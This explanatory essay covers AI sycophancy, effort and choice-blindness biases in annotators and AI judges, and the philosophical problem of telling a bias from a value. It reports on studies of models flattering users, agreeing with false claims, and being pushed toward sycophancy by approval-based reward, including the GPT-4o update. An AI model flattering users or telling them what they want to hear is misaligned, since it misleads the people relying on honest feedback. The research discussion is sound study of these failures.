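
This term doesn't cancel, so a reward model trained on many such choices would score praise highly. An assistant trained to earn high scores from it would then praise everyone's drafts, including those that took five minutes to write.

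AI researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim although it can otherwise answer correctly, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user directly. If the assistant accepts the restorer's claim that her hull is among the best of its type, it reinforces a false merit belief. Calling her a brilliant shipwright is also flattery, but might not affect that belief. A model can be prone to one form and not another. One of the four tests in *Syco-bench* measures whether a model favors an idea more when it comes from the user than from someone else, and results on the four tests are only weakly related across models.

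Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) give early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five assistants of the time for feedback on math solutions, arguments and poems, with and without a sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really like the poem". GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback was more positive with the sentence than without it. The feedback was often more positive when the user claimed to have written or liked the text, and it was more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

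A claim of authorship was enough to change the feedback, but the prompts didn't mention how long the writing had taken, so this doesn't show that effort mattered. Researchers could test whether effort matters by keeping "I wrote this" in every prompt and varying only whether the user says it took an afternoon or a year.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from earlier research on helpful answers. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also favored truthful answers.

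OpenAI later saw the problem in a product. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, OpenAI says it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it before the release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

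The episode is good evidence that users' approval can push a model toward flattery, and that a brief trial may not reveal the problem. But OpenAI doesn't mention effort in either account, and users who simply enjoy agreement would produce the same ratings as users who need to justify their work.

The newest measurements suggest that paid annotators and volunteers contribute less to the problem than the early evidence implied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. For HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also used, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, scored how strongly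 each answer agreed with the user.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | Unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +15.1 | +8.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +11.5 | +7.9 |
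| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +3.1 | −1.5 |

In all three datasets, people favored agreement more when the user was right about her own actions or work than they did overall, and agreement is usually appropriate in those cases. Inappropriate agreement was only 2.3 percentage points more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones in HH-RLHF, 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. A reward model could still overgeneralize from justified agreement and reward agreement of any kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility but did not train a model on the data to test it.

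Flattery can also come from an AI judge, without any human effort. In a second experiment, the researchers had a language model write grading instructions for 20 attractive values they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that "validate their views", meaning the user's. A small model trained to satisfy the 20 sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions, so the result shows that badly worded instructions can increase sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

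Farzi and colleagues found that AI judges are biased toward the narrator, which could make this worse. They showed four models arguments between Wikipedia editors and asked whose behavior was more problematic. The models named the editor who had made a personal attack 66.7% of the time when every speaker had a username, but 58.5% of the time when the attacker's name was replaced with "Me". The experiment tested how models assign blame, not how they rate the quality of work, but a judge with this bias might also overrate a draft that a user presents as her own.

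Personal information had a larger effect than the grading instructions. OpenAI had said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user directly before her message, and inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7.0. A profile of someone else made little difference.

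One of their test messages comes from a student who has built a college application essay around a doubtful statistic. The essay is due in three days, and the student asks whether it is on the right track. The restorer's request for feedback on her article is similar, since in both cases honest criticism would mean that much of the work had been wasted. But the researchers varied the information the models had about the user, not the amount of work the user had done, so it is only an inference that an assistant would be more agreeable if the user's profile mentioned nine years of restoration instead of nine weeks.

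Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an assistant may need to ignore a user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. The restorer's assistant could then compare her claims about the hull with the survey before consulting anything it had stored about the nine years.

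## What tests of annotators and AI judges have found

Measurements of sycophancy record which answers people prefer, but not how firmly they hold those preferences or whether choosing helped to form them. Psychologists have a method for testing this, which researchers have now tried on the people and models that supply training data.

The psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues introduced the trick in 2005. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People objected on the spot only 13% of the time. In most other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they hadn't picked. The researchers called this choice blindness.

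### Annotators who don't object

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the trick to the annotation of AI answers. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of the comparisons, Wu showed them a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for their reasons. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

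Across the 200 swaps, people pointed out the mistake 18 times, or 9%. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected. In 69 of the other 182 swaps, the person's reasons described the answer she had chosen, although a different one was on the screen, so the lack of an objection doesn't show that a swap fooled someone. In 42 cases, or 21% of all swaps, the reasons fitted the swapped answer. The reasons in the remaining 71 were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it".

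An earlier experiment with investment and pension choices had a similar result. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* reports that 20% of the responses from people who did not detect the swap implied a real change of preference, while 62% were consistent with the original preference.

Some people probably notice the swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, while they chose between pictures. Their pupils widened after a swap whether or not they reported it. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because an annotator who notices but stays silent leaves the same wrong label in the data.

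That is true only if something has changed the label. In ordinary annotation, the system stores the first click, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Wu's experiment therefore shows that annotators would rarely catch an error in the record of their choices, not that 91% of labels are wrong. Such errors do happen. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

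Before any swap, participants' choices in Wu's paper agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This may be more worrying than the paper's more dramatic figures, because many of those first choices may have reflected little real preference.

### Whether a swap changes what people want

In a later experiment with faces, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, 2013) asked people to choose from the same pairs a second time. People repeated their first choice 93.3% of the time when they had received the face they picked, but only 56.6% of the time when the researchers had swapped it for the other face. Because the researchers decided which choices to swap, the experiment avoids Chen and Risen's objection that a choice may only reveal what a person already liked.

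People also spend longer looking at a face they have to defend, and that alone might make it more appealing. To check, the researchers handed some people the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending they had chosen it. These people kept to their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% after a swap in the same experiment, so extra looking can't explain the whole effect.

The change may not last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that swaps altered ratings of faces on the same day, but they detected no difference when 25 people rated the faces again about two weeks later.

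Changes to political opinions seem to last longer, at least when people argue for the new opinion. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) gave 140 people a tablet survey that secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. A week later, 41% of those accepted answers were still on the new side, while 12% of unaltered answers had switched sides.

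People were more likely to accept a change when they were already unsure, so the 41% partly reflects weak opinions. A fairer comparison counts every altered answer, including those that people corrected. On a 100-point scale, people's views on these questions had moved about 13 points toward the false answer a few minutes later and about 5 points after a week. Among the accepted answers, the immediate shift was about 10 points larger when people had to give reasons than when they only confirmed the answer. A developer who asks annotators to explain their choices in the hope of more careful work might therefore also make arbitrary choices stick.

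Johansson and colleagues think self-perception explains such changes better than dissonance does, mainly because pupils did not widen after unnoticed swaps in an eye-tracking study, which suggested that people felt no conflict. Grassi and colleagues' results weaken that argument, but they give little support to dissonance, since widened pupils can mean surprise without discomfort. Nobody in these experiments had worked for anything, so they are evidence that a preference can follow from a belief about one's past, but not that effort can also produce one.

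### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To test how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu also trained models of two sizes on the 160,800 comparisons in the HH-RLHF training set, after reversing a random share of the labels. The smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. But accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

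The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose that people prefer answer A with probability $p$, and someone reverses a random share $s$ of the labels. The data will then show A winning with probability

$$p(1-s)+(1-p)s$$

If the probability of preferring A is $p = 0.9$ and each label has a $s = 0.2$ chance of being flipped, A is labeled the winner 74% of the time. The score gap that fits a 90% preference is $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$, and the gap that fits 74% is $\ln(0.74/0.26)\approx1.05$. The gap shrinks by more than half, but A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which option scores higher. With enough data, random errors don't change the order as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

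A shrinking gap is therefore less alarming than it sounds, but the errors still did harm. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as we would expect from labels that contain no information. But the scores the reward model gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The smaller model trained on these labels also tended to give longer answers higher scores.

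Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. An effort bias would probably cause errors mostly among close pairs, where a slight lean is enough to decide the choice.

But Wu's errors were random, so they pulled every score gap toward zero. A consistent effort bias would move the gaps toward the answers that annotators had worked on, and we can't tell from Wu's percentages how much of this bias a reward model could tolerate. Wu also didn't train a reward model on the 50 participants' choices, so the human experiment and the label experiment are linked only by argument.

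### Consistency checks and the restorer

If some labels have no real preference behind them, developers could try to find and remove them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort annotators' responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to choose. A constructed preference forms while the person is answering and changes with whatever they happen to notice. A measurement artifact comes from a misread or badly designed task and has nothing to do with dissonance. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may not be fully settled.

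The researchers looked for cases where an annotator had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, about 20% of such pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, about 36% of pairs differed by that much. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 and an equivalent request in different words as 0.

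They then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM, labeling 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures depend heavily on the topic, because the researchers treat a shifting opinion of a greeting as no opinion and a shifting opinion of a controversial answer as a constructed preference.

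Removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This happened because less consistent annotators tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is a bias and not just noise. However, part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect. Someone who gives every dangerous request 100 can't be inconsistent about them, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Filtering may therefore remove some careful annotators along with the careless ones. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering produces a better reward model.

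Their checks would do nothing to detect a sincere dissonance artifact that a person has held for years. Suppose that researchers applied all four to the restorer:

| Check | What the researchers would vary | What the restorer would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | Ask in March and again in October | Refuse to trade both times |
| Wording | Ask whether she would "sell" her boat or "keep" it | Keep it either way |
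| Order | Describe the better boat first or last | Still prefer her own |
| Related questions | Ask about insurance, lending and repairs | Treat the boat as precious throughout |

She would pass easily, and a developer who followed the scheme would use her answers as a strong training signal. Ghafouri and colleagues point out a similar gap, where an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent even if the developer meant something else.

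The checks could even favor the artifact. If the surveyors' report has left another owner unsure, so that he would trade on some days but not on others, his answers would get less weight than hers, even though his wavering might be the more accurate response to an ordinary boat. Consistency is good evidence that a person has a preference, but we can't tell from it whether discomfort produced that preference.

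### AI judges and their earlier choices

Replacing annotators with language models may not avoid the problem, even though a model has no past commitment to justify. Wu tested 15 models as judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are no longer current. Each model picked the better of two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time, and models were more likely to accept it when their first preference had been weak.

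A model has an advantage over a person here because it can consult its earlier reply, which is still in the conversation. When Wu had the models state only their choice, without reasons, four of the 15 became significantly easier to mislead. The share of false statements that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught almost all of the false statements.

The models switched far more often when Wu described their choice correctly but told them that the other answer was much better and they should reconsider. The median model switched 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error invalidated the test for the other two.) This is close to the opposite of effort justification, since the models usually dropped their choice after one unsupported remark instead of defending it.

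When nobody objects, models can still favor what they have already chosen. Wu cites Zhuang and colleagues, who found this bias in AI agents acting as evaluators, and Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models were overconfident in their first choices but too sensitive to criticism.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested an AI model for something closer to dissonance. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about a neutral topic in statistics, and then rate him on four questions. They told it to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions. In their second study, with 900 runs, they ordered the model to write a particular essay in half of the runs. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely which side to argue, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. Its average ratings of Putin, in standard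 deviations from the overall mean, were:

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Writing an essay for or against Putin, rather than a neutral one, shifted the model's ratings of him by about a third more when the model appeared to have a choice. Another model rated the essays, and differences in their quality did not explain the larger shift.

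GPT-4o therefore showed the pattern dissonance theory predicts for people but the 39-laboratory replication failed to find in students. Eddie Harmon-Jones, who criticized that replication, is one of Lehr's co-authors. One possible reason for the result is that GPT-4o learned from many texts in which psychologists and journalists describe the effect as real. It could then be reproducing what people have written about human behavior, even if the behavior itself is weaker or less common than they describe.

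The size of the effect is also hard to compare with human results. Ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by d = 4.18 with apparent choice and d = 3.23 without it, which are very large effects by the standards of psychology. But *d* divides the difference between group means by the spread within each group. Here that spread is between runs of a single model, which is more like the variation in one person's repeated answers than the variation between people.

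In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first of Lehr's two studies but supplied the essay themselves in some runs. GPT-4o's opinion of Putin moved in the direction of the essay whether the model had written it or been given it. This is strong evidence that the basic shift doesn't require the model to justify anything it has done, since any text in the conversation can influence what comes next.

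The first study didn't vary choice, so Cummins and colleagues didn't retest the effect of choice, which is the more interesting result. They argue that small changes in a prompt often alter a model's output in ways that seem strange to people, and that apparent choice may be another such change. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they only ever claimed that the model mimics dissonance, and they present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. A useful next test would still offer the model a choice but word it in several ways that shouldn't matter, to see whether choice has an effect of its own.

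For a developer of AI judges, the cause may matter less than the result. If a judge writes a case for one answer before scoring both, that case may bias the scores, and so may an argument from the user. The developer can reduce this bias by starting a new conversation for each judgment and leaving out everything the judge doesn't need. The restorer can't set aside nine years in the same way before she looks at the listing.

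Testing an AI judge in a fresh conversation would also help explain why it favors text it wrote. If it still favored the text with no record of having written it, it could not be justifying an earlier choice. A preference for its own style would be the more likely reason.

### An experiment on effort and reward models

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that reward models trained on human choices can closely mirror how annotators weigh conflicting principles, although the language models trained afterwards may not. If annotators consistently favor their own work, a reward model could presumably learn that preference too. Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested this. A test would need to vary how hard annotators work and then train reward models on their labels.

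Everyone in such an experiment would need to judge the same texts, so that extra work couldn't make a text better. Researchers could prepare pairs of articles, one long and one short, and scramble the paragraphs in some of them. One group of annotators would reassemble the long article in each pair, a second group the short one, and a third group neither. The first two groups would work until each article matched the original exactly, much as the builders in the IKEA experiment all made the same box. Everyone would then read both articles and choose the better one for a stranger to read.

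Suppose working on an article makes people five percentage points more likely to choose it. If the articles are otherwise equally popular, the first group would choose the long one 55% of the time and the second group 45%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 390 choices in each group, or more if each person makes several.

The researchers would next train a reward model on each group's choices and use all three models to score new articles that nobody had worked on. If effort has distorted the scores, length should raise scores more in the first model than in the second. This would test the omitted-variable problem directly, because the groups differ only in whether the long or the short article required effort.

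Training on choices alone might be impractical, since few people will unscramble as many articles as HH-RLHF has pairs. An easier version would measure the bias toward longer answers in a few hundred people, then reproduce it in existing labels by reversing some of them to favor the longer answer. Wu's method would work almost unchanged, with biased errors in place of random ones.

Two additions would help show whether dissonance was responsible. Some annotators could spend as long reading an article as others spent assembling it, to separate effort from familiarity. The researchers could also vary whether people were free to refuse the work and how well it paid. Dissonance theory predicts the strongest lean among those who freely agreed to a tedious job for very little pay. If decent pay removed the lean, developers would have reason to worry less about professional annotators and more about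 users, who rate drafts they have worked on without pay.

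## Whether a learner can tell a bias from a value

Researchers can call an annotator's effort bias a distortion because she is judging for strangers. The restorer's assistant can't settle the question that way, because the restorer did the work herself and will live with whichever boat she ends up owning.

In the earlier example, her boat is worth 60 to her for its qualities alone and the boat in the listing is worth 80, but she refuses to swap for any boat worth less than 90. At least two models fit this behavior. In Model A, she judges the quality of both boats correctly and places an extra value of 30 on having restored hers. In Model B, she values only quality but overestimates the quality of the boat she restored by 30.

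| | Model A: she values the history | Model B: she misjudges the quality |
|---|---|---|
| What her boat is really worth to her | 60 + 30 = 90 | 60 |
| What she takes it to be worth | 90 | 60 + 30 = 90 |
| Boats she would accept in exchange | Those worth more than 90 | Those worth more than 90 |
| Effect of swapping for the boat worth 80 | She loses 10 | She gains 20 |

Allowing for random error in her choices, as the Bradley–Terry formula does, doesn't help distinguish the models, because the gap between the boats' scores is 10 in both. Other kinds of choice don't help either. The insurance she buys and the price she would accept from a museum both depend on the same score of 90. If someone offered her a sister ship that a stranger had restored, she would add nothing for history in Model A and make no error in Model B, so both models would predict the same choice. Her assistant could predict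 everything she did for another nine years and still be unable to determine whether a swap would be good for her.

A randomized experiment would leave the same gap. Suppose researchers gave 200 people identical dinghies and chose at random which half had to assemble theirs. If the builders then asked $30 more to sell their dinghies, the work must have caused the difference. But the experiment wouldn't show whether they asked for more because they value having built the dinghy or because they overrate it.

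*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) makes a similar point about a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Being given a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as much. But the experiment can't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. With the dinghies, too, the people who built nothing could be the ones making the mistake, if they never looked closely enough to see how well the parts fit.

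### Why the simplest account doesn't help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. They also assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

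The first part of the proof pairs any set of wants, such as a wish to see the boat at the bottom of the harbor, with a planner that ignores those wants and does whatever the restorer actually does. Together they predict her behavior perfectly, so her behavior rules out no wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add an earlier result about how badly an assistant can do without knowing her wants. Whatever the assistant does, under some set of wants it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

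The obvious reply is that a planner which ignores the restorer's wants is a silly theory, and that we should prefer the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. Any account that predicts her behavior can be run to produce a description of that behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such description. But three absurd accounts consist of little more than the description itself:

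- She wants nothing, and simply acts as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she succeeds perfectly.
- At every moment she wants to do anything else, and she fails perfectly.

Each adds only a few lines of code to the description, so all three are among the simplest accounts. A sensible account would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. This last claim is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Even if it is wrong, the sensible account only ties with the absurd ones.

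Favoring simpler accounts also fails to distinguish any sensible account from its mirror image, in which the person's wants are all reversed and her planner selects actions that work against them. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behavior, and the reversals add almost no code. The restorer's two models are similarly close, since a programmer could turn Model A into Model B by moving the 30 from the line for what she wants to the line for what she perceives.

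Still, people infer each other's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions easily rule out the wish to sink the boat. They help less in choosing between Models A and B, because reasonable people disagree about whether nine years of work is a good reason to keep a boat.

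Knowing how someone reaches a decision could help tell a bias from a value when her behavior alone can't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables stood for, we could check whether it estimated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior. Nobody can yet examine the restorer's brain this way to find where the 30 enters the decision.

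### Teaching a machine about biases

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by specifying in advance which biases a learner should account for. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which even a short delay sharply reduces a reward's value. The paper modeled this discounting by dividing a reward's value by $1+kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ is the strength of the bias.

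Suppose that $k$ is 1, a donut is worth 10, and a healthy meal one step further on is worth 15. Three steps before the donut, the meal looks better, because its discounted value is $15/5=3$ and the donut's is $10/4=2.5$. At the donut shop's door, the donut is worth 10 and the meal only $15/2=7.5$. A person who doesn't foresee this change sets out for the meal and ends up with the donut.

In one test by Evans and colleagues, a simulated person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long detour to reach the café. Their program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because temptation could explain both the donuts and the detour. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

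This was an advance over treating every mistake as random. But the program reached its answer only because the researchers had decided that the pull of a nearby donut was a bias. They checked the answer against other people's opinions, and those people may have shared that assumption. A developer could write an effort bias into a program in the same way and subtract 30 from the restorer's boat, but that would simply assume Model B.

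Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned their moves through small mazes. To avoid the impossibility result, they had to assume either that they knew what the person wanted in some mazes or that the person was close to rational.

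When people's wants were known in some mazes, the wants inferred for the others yielded 89.5% of the available reward on average. The figure was 86.4% under the assumption that people were nearly rational, and 79.7% under the assumption that they made only random errors. Using a neural network as the planner itself reduced the reward. For a fully rational person, an exact planning program yielded 98.1%, about ten points more than the network.

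Shah and colleagues also tested a system without the assumption of near-rationality. For the fully rational person, it predicted moves in new mazes better than the system with the assumption (72.4% against 63.6%). But acting on the wants it inferred earned only 2.6% of the available reward, compared with 88.5% for the other system. A developer who judged the two by their predictions would have picked the one that learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

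Neither assumption helps much with the restorer. She could be close to rational in both models. Learning from known wants would require a case where she had worked hard on something and we already knew how much she ought to value it, which is what is in dispute. We know that she would rather pay less for identical diesel, but we can learn little from her behavior at the fuel dock about how she judges things she has made. Shah and colleagues themselves say that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

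More recent work clarifies the problem more than it solves it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning to act well, and prove that inferring their preferences is possible in some settings and impossible in others. This approach suits a beginner whose mistakes fade with practice, but the restorer's attachment shows no sign of fading. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticizes methods that give less weight to every response in a situation where bias is likely, because some people avoid the bias. Weighting each response separately is more precise, but someone still has to identify which responses are biased.

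Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, come closest to the restorer's case. They prove that for some biases, a biased person in one world behaves exactly like an unbiased person in another. Suppose half of the restorer's trips are good, but she perceives 40% of the bad ones as good. She will count 70% of all her trips as good, because $0.5+0.4\times0.5=0.7$. She will behave just like an unbiased owner whose trips really are good 70% of the time, provided both learn in the same way from the same starting beliefs.

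They also prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. In their model, the observer makes one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a person who was confident in it and discounts bad news keeps choosing it. In the boat example, the observer would arrange a series of miserable trips.

The method assumes that the observer can remove everything the person values about the option, but a leak that spoils a trip doesn't remove the nine years. If the restorer kept the boat after a terrible summer, she might be ignoring the evidence, as in Model B, or she might have been keeping it for reasons other than sailing. Biechy and colleagues show how to tell a bias from an unusual environment, but telling it from a value is a further problem.

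### The same dispute in economics

Economists also infer what people want from their choices, and they disagree about what to do when those choices seem irrational. One approach, preference purification, treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without reasoning errors. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found no such agent, and economists have not explained how it would form its preferences.

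They illustrate this with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. He knows everything about how cake tastes and what it does to his health. He may still have no reason to rank one above the other, and if so, he makes no error by taking whichever is nearer. Similarly, a restorer with unlimited reasoning ability would know every fact about both boats, but she might still want the one she restored. Model B assumes that her inner self cares only about quality, and reasoning alone can't establish that.

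Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. They are more skeptical when economists explain a choice by saying that someone acted as if she had false beliefs. In a famous lottery puzzle, people choose as if they misjudged the odds, even though the experimenter has just told them the odds and they could repeat them. If the restorer can accurately repeat what the survey found, Model B may likewise predict her choices but misdescribe what she thinks.

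A defender of purification can answer that correcting an error doesn't require a complete inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, so we can distrust a preference that came from overconfidence without claiming to know what an inner self wants. (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, replying to Hausman in *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize.) *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs no inner agent because it can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together.

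These are good answers when the restorer contradicts herself, for example by trusting surveyors about every boat but her own. They don't show which model is right when she is consistent. She can, without contradiction, believe that a boat is ordinary and want to keep it because she restored it.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another if, roughly, a person never chooses the second when the first is available. This avoids asking what she really wants. Where her choices conflict, they accept that there is no clear answer. The restorer has turned down every boat worth less than 90, so on this rule keeping hers is better than taking one of those, whichever model is true.

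Bernheim and Rangel must still decide whether the nine years she spent restoring the boat are part of what she is choosing or only a circumstance that affects how she chooses. They suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision for her. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, so its color is part of the option. The boat would still be one she had restored if her assistant made the choice, so its history seems to be part of the option too. The time at which she chooses is a circumstance, however. If she had agreed in her first year to accept any better boat when the work was done, that choice would conflict with her refusal now, and their rule would not determine which one to follow.

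They also allow an analyst to set aside a choice if the person misunderstood her options. Their example is an American in London who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. The pedestrian hasn't chosen to be hit by a car. By the same reasoning, the restorer's refusal to swap is suspect if she refuses because she thinks a rotten hull is sound. So the analyst still has to work out which model is true to decide which choices to count.

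*Choices, situations, and happiness* makes the more basic objection that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with perfectly rational people and unlimited data. Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they never claimed choices could reveal this. They think choices deserve respect because they are the person's own, not because they are evidence of something else. This position is coherent, and *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that it withstands Sugden's criticism. But it is a moral commitment, and an assistant that adopted it would not have learned it from the restorer's choices.

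Infante and colleagues suggest a modest alternative, which they call regularization. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to resolve inconsistencies in the patient's answers to an old questionnaire to choose a treatment, but can do so without claiming to have found what the patient truly wanted. An assistant could likewise use Model A or Model B as a working rule for planning, but this would not justify telling the restorer that she "really" wants the other boat.

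### Evidence that could separate the models

The simplest extra evidence is the restorer's own explanation. It would support Model B if she cites a belief about merit, and Model A if she cites a special attachment. Using it assumes that she is sincere and knows her own reasons. People in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained choices they had never made, so her explanation is not conclusive.

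A bet would test her belief more directly. Infante and colleagues describe how the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer people's beliefs from the gambles they accept. Suppose a panel of sailors who know neither boat's history will try both and vote for the better one. If the restorer bets on her own boat at even odds, she probably overrates it. If she bets against it and still refuses to swap, she apparently knows how other sailors would judge it. This assumes that she bets to win money, but some owners would bet on their own boat out of loyalty, as sports fans bet on their team.

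The assistant could also show her the survey, explain that effort can make people value something more, and see whether she changes her mind. If she then gives up the attachment, it probably depended on a mistake. But nobody seems to have tested whether learning about the effect weakens it, so her response would be hard to interpret. The test also assumes that her informed opinion should overrule her earlier one. Ferreira defends this kind of standard in *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, where a preference counts as a mistake if the person doesn't identify with it.

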